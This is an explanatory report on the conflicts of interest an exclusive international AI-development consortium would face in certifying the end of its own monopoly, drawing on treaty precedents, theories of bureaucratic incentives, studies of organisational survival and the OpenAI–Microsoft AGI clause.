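# Conflicts of interest when an exclusive AI consortium certifies the end of its own monopoly

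## What an exclusive AI consortium is and who would declare its monopoly over

An exclusive AI consortium would be an international body with the sole legal right to develop AI above a set level of capability or computing power. The idea comes from researchers and campaigners who fear that companies and countries racing to build more capable AI will neglect safety and could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A developer without rivals could slow down or stop when it needed to. But it would also have a monopoly over what may become the most valuable technology in the world. In this report, "exclusivity" means both the consortium's sole right to develop such AI and the ban on anyone else doing so.

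Finke observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that most proposals to restrict AI development envisage an end to the restrictions. Someone then has to formally find that the conditions for ending exclusivity have been met. That finding is the end certificate, and whoever issues it is the certifier. The certifier could be the consortium itself, its member states or an outside panel. If it is the consortium, the people making the decision have posts, budgets and standing that depend on the answer. They may still answer correctly, but they have reasons to prefer one answer whether or not it is true.

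No exclusive AI consortium exists as of December 2026. Governments cooperate on AI in looser ways. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up science with AI and widen researchers' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Joint development has only been proposed, and many proposals stop short of exclusivity, which would make development by outsiders illegal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could build its own frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led allied project that would bring in most of the largest training runs by getting the best chips first and including private developers, without banning development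 elsewhere.

### Two designs

The plainest version of an exclusive AI consortium is MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can match or beat people at most kinds of work. MAGIC would be the world's only advanced AI facility, and it would be illegal to train a model anywhere else using more than a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that go into training). That is low by current standards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to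 block larger runs and would control exports of advanced chips. Inside the facility, researchers would start with systems at about the level of GPT-4, try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe, and only then move slowly to stronger ones.

Under Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal, the consortium, MAGIC, would stop building and wait for new evidence if it could not prove its systems safe. They give no rule for what happens if the evidence is good and outsiders ask to be let back in, and they don't say who would decide. This is partly because they set aside the laws and rules that would enforce the ban. The only change to the ban they foresee is that MAGIC would tighten it by lowering the computing power threshold as better algorithms allow developers to do more with less.

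In the follow-up policy paper *Taking control* (2025), Miotti proposes that MAGIC would set the threshold and update it over time, and could also design the tests that supply evidence of safety. "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" would go ahead with powerful AI once they had compelling evidence that they could build it safely. That permission covers the consortium's own work, and Miotti states no condition for lifting the ban on others. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot.

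Forethought, a research organisation, has drawn up a design for an AGI project that resembles a company with governments as shareholders. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) calls the design "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The note is work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but it includes a draft treaty, so readers can work out what the rules would do.

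Under that draft, the United States would hold 52% of the equity. The other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries vote in proportion to their equity, and companies get no votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The main proposal, but not the draft treaty, also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founding members for major decisions.

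The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and it would own the resulting models. Members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold, only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that the model could do little to automate AI research. The project could therefore license outsiders to build some very large models while keeping for itself those that speed up AI development.

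Forethought's proposal sets no rule for ending the monopoly. It asks for "at least a short-term monopoly" and calls the treaty an interim arrangement, with definitive arrangements to follow by a final deadline. Those arrangements could renew the monopoly. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived, but it would be judging how capable the AI had become, not whether outsiders could safely build it.

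Under the draft's voting rules, amending the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could block an amendment but not pass one alone. Changing the compute threshold is not listed as a major decision, and the draft leaves it to the project. Read literally, that means a simple majority is enough, so the United States could by itself raise the threshold until the ban applied to nobody, or keep it in place against the wishes of every other member. Finke makes the general point that raising a compute limit far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement.

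Formal votes might also matter less than they seem to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether AI progress could be so fast and concentrated that the first project to build AGI could dominate every other actor. The project might then hand power back, "but that would be the project's choice". Forethought does not know how likely this scenario is, but the note gives it as one reason to make the arrangement explicitly temporary from the start.

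### How existing treaties end

Treaty law offers little precedent. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear arms, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mostly deal with withdrawal by individual states. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either party withdraw after "extraordinary events", as the United States did in 2002. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, any signatory could end the treaty for all of them by giving notice, without explanation. START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, had a fifteen-year term with an optional extension. None of these treaties required anyone to certify that the original danger had passed.

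Whoever drafts the terms of an end certificate will therefore have little precedent to work from. The treaties surveyed oblige states to hold back, and none of them created a sole developer with its own staff and revenue, so they cannot show how such a body would behave when its monopoly was due to end.

Finke also grades the conditions that a future agreement might use. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but tracks risk poorly. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research together with society's readiness for advanced AI, tracks risk best but is harder to verify because experts have to judge it. The certifier's interests matter because the conditions that track risk most closely also leave the most to judgement.

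Finke expects companies that want to build to try to satisfy any condition for ending the agreement, whatever its purpose. Finke also writes that "an actor may dedicate resources to keep the agreement in place", even after safe development has become possible. If the condition were an absence of AI incidents, such an actor could stage some. Finke does not single out the staff of a consortium, but they would fit this description. The paper recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions and that the parties be required to agree to them by a deadline, since an organisation acting alone might set them too loosely or too strictly.

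### Three acts and the people with a stake

Ending exclusivity involves three tasks, and one body might perform all of them. The first is producing the safety evidence by running tests, estimating risks and writing up the results. The second is reviewing that evidence and deciding whether to issue the end certificate. The third is making the legal decision, by amending the treaty, lifting the threshold or repealing national bans.

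Miotti's version of MAGIC would develop the evaluations, share the judgement with world leaders and control the threshold. In Forethought's design, the hired companies would presumably generate most of the evidence and the member governments would vote, but no one is assigned the job of certifying. Giving governments the vote leaves part of the conflict of interest in place if the consortium still supplies the evidence.

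Scher and colleagues propose halting all advanced AI development, with no exclusive developer, under an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. Their possible conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI reliably do what people intend), an expert consensus that the methods work, and a globally monitored AI project. Finke assumes that everyone outside such a project would stay under the old restrictions. If so, lifting the halt would make the project an exclusive developer, and the question of how to end that exclusivity would arise again.

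Six groups stand to lose something when exclusivity ends.

| Who | What exclusivity gives them |
|---|---|
| Director general | Command of the only lawful project of its kind, and the access to heads of government that comes with it |
| Senior managers | Budgets, staff and posts that have no equivalent elsewhere while the ban lasts |
| Researchers | Computing power and models that nobody outside may lawfully have, and the reputation and funding with which Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to recruit |
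| Support staff | Work in security, inspection and administration, some of which exists only because of the ban |
| Contractors | Paid work on training runs larger than they could fund themselves, with no lawful rival outside the project |
| Member governments | A share of control and profit: for the United States an entrenched lead, for smaller states a say they would otherwise lack |

Nobody has yet held any of these posts, so the gains are mostly inferred from the proposed rules. A researcher would have more at stake than a security guard, who can find similar work elsewhere, because the non-compete clause that Hausenloy and colleagues recommend would keep the researcher out of similar AI projects after leaving MAGIC. A contractor might even want the monopoly to end early if it expected to receive the project's intellectual property, which Forethought's draft allows the project to pass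 to private companies.

### The neutral date

This report measures bias from a neutral date, which is when a certifier with the same information as the consortium but no stake in the outcome would end exclusivity. Late bias is a preference for ending exclusivity after that date, and early bias is a preference for ending it before.

The definition includes "the same information" because the neutral date depends on what was known at the time. If it turns out that opening would have been safe two years before the certificate, the neutral date does not move back two years, because nobody could have known that then. Disinterested people would also not all choose the same day. Finke points out that governments may be more or less cautious about AI risk than a council of experts. In practice, the neutral date is therefore a range, and a gap of a few months is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

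A long delay does not prove that the consortium is biased toward ending its monopoly late, either. Ending the monopoly may be irreversible, because once an outside developer has trained a dangerous system or published the method for building one, no later vote can undo that. A needless year of waiting loses a year of benefits, but the consortium can stop waiting at any time. Scher and colleagues, who have no consortium to protect, argue for a halt that could last decades. They reason that because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, leaders should prepare for a long pause even if they later decide a shorter one is enough.

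A small calculation shows how closely honest caution and self-interest can resemble each other. Suppose that the safety evidence contains a hidden flaw with probability *p*, that opening in spite of the flaw would do damage *L*, and that another year of study would catch the flaw with probability *q*. A year's delay costs *c* in lost benefits. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

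In an invented example, *c* is 1, *L* is 100 and *q* is one half. A certifier with no stake waits while *p* is above 2% and opens once it falls below. If the certifier instead gains privately from each further year of exclusivity, by half as much as the delay harms the public, a year's wait is a net loss of only 0.5 to that certifier, who waits until *p* reaches 1%. But a certifier with no stake who puts the damage at 200 instead of 100 also waits until *p* reaches 1%. The two would sign on the same day, and both could truthfully cite the remaining risk as their reason for waiting.

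An early end to the monopoly is just as hard for outsiders to interpret. Scher and colleagues warn that a ban may fail, and that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of dropping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A certifier with good intelligence about such a project might honestly decide that letting more developers in sooner was the lesser risk. If the intelligence had to stay secret, outsiders would see only a certificate that the public evidence did not yet seem to justify.

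## Budgets, prestige and fear of blame as reasons to delay

A certifier's motive is hard to infer from the date on an end certificate, because honest caution and self-interest can lead to the same date. It is more useful to ask what reasons a certifier might have to wait, and whether people in comparable jobs have acted on such reasons. Economists and political scientists have written about four that apply here: officials may want a bigger budget, enjoy the prestige of their work, sincerely believe that the danger persists, or fear blame if something goes wrong.

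### Budgets

The economist William Niskanen set out the best-known theory of the budget motive in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He assumed that officials try to maximise the total budget of their agency, or "bureau". Salary, perquisites, power, patronage and public reputation all rise with the budget, and even an official who cares only about doing good needs money to do it. He also assumed that a bureau offers its whole programme to the legislature for a lump sum, whereas a firm sells by the unit. The legislature can only accept or reject the offer, so the bureau can charge the most that the legislature would pay.

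Suppose the legislature values each further unit of a service at *V* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the quantity it already has. The most it would pay for *Q* units is then *aQ* − *bQ*²/2. If producing them costs *cQ* + *dQ*², the bureau expands until its budget just covers the cost, at *Q* = 2(*a* − *c*)/(*b* + 2*d*), or until another unit is worth nothing to the legislature, at *Q* = *a*/*b*, whichever comes first. In Niskanen's example (*a* = 200, *b* = 1, *c* = 75, *d* = 0.25), a competitive industry would supply 100 units and leave its customers with a surplus of 5,000. The bureau supplies about 167 and leaves them no surplus, because it spends it all on extra units that cost more than they are worth. Suppliers of specialised inputs earn a surplus of about 3,500 from the bureau, against 1,250 from the competitive industry.

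If the public gains nothing on balance from a bureau, it has no reason to defend it. Niskanen therefore expected the main interest in preserving a bureau to come from the bureau itself and its suppliers. An AI consortium's suppliers would include the companies that build its data centres and make its chips. He also expected bureaus to promote their own services and to favour restrictions on entry, since a legislature with an alternative would pay less. The consortium's exclusivity is an extreme restriction on entry.

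Niskanen's model explains how large a bureau grows but leaves out time. It predicts a bias toward late certification only if we also assume that the consortium's budget would fall when exclusivity ended. If member states had already agreed to pay the same amount afterwards for inspecting other developers, a director who cared only about the budget would have no reason to delay. Such a director might also prefer larger training runs now to a longer monopoly.

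Miller and Moe noted in 1983 that critics had mostly attacked the assumption that officials maximise budgets. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) supports those critics. It compared the spending preferences of senior US federal executives with those of the public and found that the executives tended to want less spending, even in their own departments' fields. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, accepted that officials want larger budgets but questioned their power to obtain them. A bureau that cannot extract the full value of its services may produce less than a private industry would.

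Conybeare also found little support for Niskanen's model in studies of government spending. A budget-maximising bureau should stop expanding once producing more would no longer increase its budget. One survey of 19 estimates found only six consistent with that, and the rest implied that the bureaus had expanded past that point. Most of these studies covered local governments, whose councils may know more about what they are buying than a national legislature does. The member states of an AI consortium would probably know less than either, because the work would be technical and secret. The consortium's bargaining position would then be closer to the strong one in Niskanen's model than that of most agencies in these studies.

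Evidence from international organisations is mixed. Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu (2007), in *Staff growth in international organizations*, collected staff numbers for 27 organisations between 1950 and 2001. In the 24 they analysed in full, staff grew by an average of 3.2% a year and the number of member states by 2.5%. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose nuclear inspectorate often serves as a model in AI proposals, went from 661 staff in 1964 to 2,136 in 2000. Its staff grew by 3.3% a year and its membership by 1.3%.

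Vaubel and colleagues expected this pattern because a state that pays a smaller share of the costs has less reason to monitor the staff. After they adjusted for changes in each organisation's tasks, a 1% increase in membership was associated with a 1.36% increase in staff. But staff and membership both rose over the period, and two series that rise together can appear related when they are not. The figure fell to 1.02 with a time trend and to 0.92 with a separate effect for each year, which largely removed the excess growth that had suggested a lack of oversight.

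Vaubel and colleagues' evidence that funders can restrain staff is more useful here. Staff growth slowed from 4.6% a year before 1985 to 1.2% afterwards, and seven organisations shrank. They attribute this mostly to the United States, which cut contributions to some organisations under President Reagan and withdrew from others. They conclude that there is no "iron law" of bureaucratic growth. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the project, which would give it the means and a reason to watch costs. If a version of MAGIC spread the bill over many members, perhaps nobody would have both. Still, a funder that profits from exclusivity may cut waste without wanting the monopoly to end.

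None of these studies examined an organisation deciding when to close. They make it plausible that managers would defend a budget if nobody stopped them, but they do not show how long managers would delay certifying the end of the monopoly to protect it. Individual pay may matter more than the total budget. Vaubel and colleagues cite earlier findings that after-tax salaries at international organisations tend to be at least 50% higher than those of comparable national officials, so some staff would have a lot to lose from closure even if the organisation had stopped growing.

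### Prestige

Much of MAGIC's appeal to researchers would come from being the only place in the world where they could do this work. Member states could keep funding the research after exclusivity ended, but researchers who came for that distinction would lose it on the day the certificate took effect.

MAGIC's security rules might strengthen researchers' attachment to the institution. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that scientists sign strict non-disclosure agreements and work in separate compartments, and that research be vetted before it is shared, even with scientists from member countries. Most academics build a reputation by publishing and can take it to another university. A MAGIC researcher with few publications would depend much more on the institution's reputation and have more reason to protect it.

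This might not cause much delay. Hausenloy and colleagues compare MAGIC with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and with the ITER fusion project. Physicists want to work at CERN because no one else has built a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, although no law stops them from doing so. An AI consortium that owned the world's largest computing clusters might likewise remain the most attractive place to work for years after outsiders regained the right to compete. Prestige could even be a reason to sign, since only one director general can declare advanced AI safe enough to open to the world, and some would rather be remembered for that than for running a laboratory a little longer.

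Nobody seems to have measured whether prestige delays the end of a public monopoly. The closest evidence is Gray's (2018) study of international economic organisations, *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, which found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented people and act independently. Causation may run in both directions, since talented people prefer active organisations. But consortium managers who had seen other organisations decline would have reason to fear that they would start losing talented staff once exclusivity ended, and they might sincerely describe that as a threat to safety.

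### Sincere belief

A certifier may also delay without wanting money or status. People who fear AI have a strong reason to apply for a job making it safe, and once hired they may sincerely believe that it is never safe enough.

The economist Canice Prendergast models this kind of selection in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007), which considers officials such as police officers and social workers, whose pay depends little on how well they do their jobs and who therefore act largely on their own convictions. In the 2004 draft, an official investigates a client's case and recommends a decision. Officials differ in how much they care about the client, and an employer who cannot see this chooses among applicants at random.

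In the simplest case, where clients benefit from an accurate decision, the people who care most about clients apply because they would work harder than whoever else might get the job. The people who care least also apply, because they can collect the wage, make little effort and not mind the consequences. If the wage is modest, people in between don't apply, so the agency hires from the two extremes. Prendergast suggests that a welfare office may attract both people who want to help claimants and people who want to turn them away.

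Applied to an AI consortium, Prendergast's model predicts two camps, one that fears advanced AI and one that badly wants to build it. If the first camp ran the safety evaluations and the second ran the training, a bias towards certifying late would be more likely if the evaluators drafted the end certificate. In the model, a high enough wage attracts everyone available, so the staff become a random sample of them. A consortium that matched AI companies' salaries might therefore have a more ordinary range of opinion than one that paid university salaries. The parallel is loose, because Prendergast's officials differ in how much they care about clients, while the consortium's staff would differ mainly in how dangerous they think AI is.

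Differences in belief can cause long delays even when everyone accepts the same evidence and the same standard of proof. In the invented example in the previous section, a certifier with no stake would open once the probability of a hidden flaw fell below 2%. Suppose that each year of testing has an even chance of exposing the flaw if there is one, and that the tests find nothing every year. A certifier who initially put the probability of a flaw at 20% gets below 2% after four years, while one who started at 80% needs eight. The second certifier has reasoned correctly, gains nothing from the extra four years, and could pass any check for financial conflicts of interest.

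Keeping such people out would be a mistake. Prendergast's first result is that an employer often does better with biased officials. Tax inspectors who are suspicious of taxpayers, for example, investigate more carefully. Somebody who expects to find a flaw in an AI system will probably search harder than somebody who thinks the worry is overblown. Member states may therefore want the worried camp to run the tests, even though the same people would be slow to sign.

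### Blame

A certifier can end exclusivity too early or too late. If it ends too early and an outside developer causes a disaster, people will know who was harmed, when it happened and who signed the certification. If it ends too late, somebody may die of a disease that an outside developer's AI would have helped to cure, but neither the patient nor the family will ever know. A certifier who fears blame will therefore worry more about ending exclusivity too early than the public interest requires.

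Drug regulators face a similar choice, and economists and doctors have argued about it for decades. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress tightened the law. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter rules had harmed patients more by delaying or blocking useful drugs than they had helped them by keeping out bad ones. Most of those patients did not know what they had missed, so they could not testify about it before Congress.

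In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains the FDA's caution by its need to protect a public image of vigilance, on which its authority rests. Approving a drug and later withdrawing it damages that image, so even an agency that is neither lazy nor greedy has a reason to wait for more evidence. Public pressure can shorten the wait. Carpenter's *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) found that the agency reviewed drugs faster when they treated diseases with wealthy patient organisations and more press coverage. People with a known disease can organise and make delay embarrassing. People who would benefit from an AI system that nobody has built yet are harder to organise, though the companies waiting to build it are no harder to organise than patients.

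Whether the FDA is too cautious depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a useful one. Clinical trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, they calculated that the accepted chance should be more than 20%. For prostate cancer, they calculated that it should be less than 2%. By this measure, the conventional standard was too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer, so drug regulation does not show that regulators always wait too long.

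Unequal blame can delay an end certificate by years. Suppose that opening when it is unsafe would do the public 20 units of harm, and that keeping exclusivity when opening would have been safe does 1 unit. Opening is then the better choice once the probability of danger falls below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. But if the certifier feels all of the first harm and only a tenth of the second, because few people notice the benefits they have lost, it waits until the probability is below about 0.5%. If each year of testing that finds no danger halves the odds of danger, the certifier waits over three years longer than is best for the public.

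The same calculation can come out the other way if the possible harm is very large, because the certifier's personal loss is limited to roughly the loss of a career. Suppose a wrong opening would do 1,000 units of harm to the public but still no more than 20 to the certifier. The public would want the probability of danger to be below 0.1% before anyone opened, but the certifier would sign at 0.5%. Fear of blame therefore produces late bias most reliably when the possible accident is serious enough to cause a scandal but not so serious that no government or press remains to assign responsibility. The catastrophes that an exclusive consortium exists to prevent may be much worse, and personal liability would then deter the certifier too little.

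The pressure on a certifier also depends on who can complain. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) describes officials who give in to unjustified demands because a refusal would bring a complaint and an investigation. Excluded AI companies would have lawyers and the attention of their governments, and could complain about every year of delay. People harmed by a premature opening could complain only afterwards. While exclusivity lasts, most of the pressure on the certifier could therefore come from those who want it to end, even if the certifier would be penalized most for ending it too soon.

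### Do public organisations ever end?

All four motives would matter less if organisations routinely closed when their work was done, but many scholars have assumed that they don't. The political economist Susan Strange asked in 1998 why international organisations never die, and the idea that government agencies are immortal is older. Four studies have since become the usual evidence, and their findings differ widely.

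Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), checked which of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), tracked federal agencies created after the Second World War. Gray classified international economic organisations by how active they were, and called those that persist in name but do very little "zombies". Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in *Death of international organizations* (2018), compiled the longest record, which covers international organisations with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat.

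| Study | Organisations | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US federal agencies, nearly all within cabinet departments | 1923–1973 | 148 survived (85%) |
| Lewis | US federal agencies created from 1946 onward | 1946–1997 | 62% ended |
| Gray | International economic organisations | 1950 to the 2010s | About 52% active, 38% zombies, 10% dead |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 intergovernmental organisations founded 1815–2005 | 1815–2015 | 218 dead (39%) |

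Kaufman and Lewis disagree largely because of how they collected their cases. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. This comparison missed agencies that were both created and abolished between those years, and many of the 1923 agencies had already survived their riskiest years. Lewis tracked each agency from its creation and so counted those that were abolished early. Lewis also included agencies outside the cabinet departments, and found that changes in political control were a major cause of termination.

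Young international organisations are also more likely to end than old ones. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, the organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within two decades. Of the 24 founded before 1900, however, 11 were still operating in 2015. A consortium would be harder to close after running a monopoly for thirty years than after five.

The two international studies also define death differently. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organisation as dead if a successor replaced it or another body absorbed it, which accounts for 101 of the 218 deaths. Without those, about one in five organisations ended without a formal successor. An organisation also counts as dead after ten years without activity, but as alive if it still meets occasionally. Gray's zombies fall between these two cases. A consortium could end up in the same condition, with a small secretariat,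 few experiments and a legal ban on everyone else that nobody had lifted. This might be worse for the public than an active monopoly, because it would keep the drawbacks of exclusivity and lose most of the research.

An AI consortium is hard to place in these figures. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with a worldwide membership survive much better than regional ones, and that technical and scientific bodies survive better than most. Both findings suggest that something like MAGIC would last a long time. But security organisations were the most likely to end without a successor, probably because a change in world politics can remove the threat they were set up to meet. MAGIC would be a scientific laboratory whose legal privileges depended on a threat, and no organisation in the data combines scientific work and dependence on a threat in the same way.

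Only four of the 218 organisations ended because their founding treaty expired. Most of the others ended because member states decided to dissolve, merge or replace them, and 48 lapsed into inactivity. These endings clustered around the world wars, decolonisation in Africa and the end of the Cold War. In a later paper, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni again identifies outside shocks as a leading cause. The studies offer no evidence that international organisations often end because they themselves judge their work complete. They also measure how long an organisation lasts, and an AI consortium could outlive its exclusivity by many decades.

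### A new mission instead of delay

Staff who want to keep their organisation can admit that they have solved the old problem and find another. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes a line of research in which officials whose central task has ended look for new tasks to justify their existence. Gray notes that an organisation may do nothing in its original field and persist by taking on a different mandate. In related work, Gray found that many economic organisations had widened their scope, often in the hope of attracting outside money.

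The standard example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later called the March of Dimes, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. It raised small donations through thousands of local volunteers and paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. In 1954 it sponsored a trial of the vaccine that was one of the largest medical trials ever held. Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan evaluated the results independently, though the foundation funded his work, and announced in April 1955 that the vaccine worked. US polio cases fell from about 29,000 that year to about 5,500 in 1957.

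The foundation had a staff, a famous name and a network of volunteers, and its purpose was disappearing, so it had strong motives for late bias. But it did not dispute the trial or claim that polio remained as dangerous as before. In 1958 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that it would turn to birth defects and arthritis. It later concentrated on the health of mothers and babies, including premature birth, and it still exists. The sociologist David Sills studied its volunteers while the vaccine was being introduced. He argued in *The Volunteers* (1957) that many had become attached to the organisation itself, and that this made a change of goal feasible.

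The foundation had advantages that an AI consortium might lack. Anyone who read a newspaper could see its success in the falling number of polio cases, whereas the absence of an AI catastrophe would not prove that outsiders could safely build advanced systems. Donors could support work on birth defects as easily as work on polio. The foundation had no legal monopoly to surrender, and it could take everything it valued to the new cause.

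An AI consortium could keep its staff, laboratories and computing clusters for a new mission, but it would have to give up its exclusivity. It might inspect other developers, test their systems or continue its safety research in the open. If member states agreed on such a role early and promised to fund it, much of the budget motive for delay and some of the prestige motive would disappear. People who sincerely believed the monopoly remained necessary would still wait for stronger evidence, and a certifier who feared blame would still have to sign the certification. This role could also create a new conflict of interest, because a consortium that expected to inspect a large AI industry would gain from letting that industry start sooner.

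## Revenue and member-state pressure as reasons to open early

A consortium could earn fees for inspecting an open AI industry only by ending its monopoly, so the prospect of those fees gives it a financial reason to open. Income from the monopoly generally gives it a reason to delay. Most organisations would have some income of each kind, so their overall financial incentive would depend on the balance between the two.

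Suppose a consortium earns *m* a year under exclusivity and would earn *o* a year afterwards, and that opening would also bring in a single payment, *S*. Waiting another year earns an extra *m* − *o* but postpones *S*, which costs *rS* at an interest rate of *r*. On revenue alone, opening is better when

*rS* > *m* − *o*.

If *m* is 10, *o* is 4 and the interest rate is 5%, *S* has to exceed 120, which is twelve years of monopoly income. A one-off payment would therefore have to be very large to tempt managers who care about the consortium's long-term finances.

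A director general with three years left in office may think differently. If money that arrives after leaving office does the director no good, the best plan is to keep the monopoly income for almost three years and sign just before leaving, so that *S* doesn't go to a successor. A payment of 20 is then enough. One-off payments are most likely to cause a bias toward opening early near the end of a director's term.

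### Equity, licences and a sale

Under Forethought's draft treaty, members share the project's profits in proportion to their investment. While the ban lasts these are monopoly profits, so shareholders have a reason to prefer delay. Forethought proposes selling some of the equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, which could strengthen that preference. Someone who buys late pays a price that already includes the monopoly profits investors expect. In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock called this a "transitional gains trap". People who buy a privilege at full price earn only ordinary returns on it, but lose heavily if the government abolishes it. New Yorkers who paid around $1 million for a taxi licence shortly before ride-hailing apps arrived suffered similar losses.

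Shareholders might still want to open early if the monopoly earned little. Forethought wants the project to be able to slow down or pause at dangerous moments, and to hold back harmful uses. A project that paused often would have high costs and few sales. If its shareholders expected the restrictions on its own products to end along with exclusivity, they might prefer to compete.

Licence fees from new entrants would give the project a more direct reason to open. Forethought's draft lets the project approve outside training runs above its compute threshold but doesn't mention a fee. An annual fee would raise *o*, the income after opening, while an entry fee would be part of *S*. Fees could also distort who gets in, because the project would gain most by approving developers who could pay a lot and would take few of its customers, whether or not they were the safest.

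A sale of the whole consortium is less straightforward, because buyers would pay more for a legal monopoly than for one developer among several. The owners would therefore do best to sell while exclusivity is still in place. Intelsat's members privatised it only after it had lost its monopoly, but nothing guarantees that order. Forethought's draft requires two thirds of the votes to transfer the project's intellectual property to a company. The United States and the other eight founders together hold 67% of the equity. If every share carried a vote, they could barely approve such a transfer on their own, and if one founder dissented, the others might need support from later members.

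### The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause

The closest precedent in AI for certifying the end of a monopoly was a clause in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. It let OpenAI end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had built AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

The clause dates from July 2019, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". According to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, OpenAI said on its website that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences did not cover such a system. The contract became public years later, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition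 of AGI was just revealed* reports that it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI judge when Microsoft's rights ended. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, published by The Information, reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that some executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but agreed because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. Both accounts may be true of different executives. Either way, nobody spent much effort on defining an event that seemed remote, and governments founding a consortium could easily make the same mistake when defining the end of its monopoly.

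By 2023 ChatGPT was very popular, and the definition of AGI had become worth arguing about. A new agreement that year reportedly added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes reporting by The Information that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This protected Microsoft, one of those investors, but it measured whether investors could expect their money rather than what the AI could do. The test looked easier to verify than "most economically valuable work", though somebody would still have had to judge what profits a system could generate. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

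The test did not settle the matter. OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, according to reporting cited by Futurism. Nolan (2025) writes in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in a podcast interview reported by The Decoder. Nadella may well have believed this, but the view also suited Microsoft's interests under its contract.

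GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found that Microsoft had supplied 85% of the money from OpenAI's limited partners, which gave it an effective veto over major changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and a large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the change. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent, and the AGI clause became part of the bargain.

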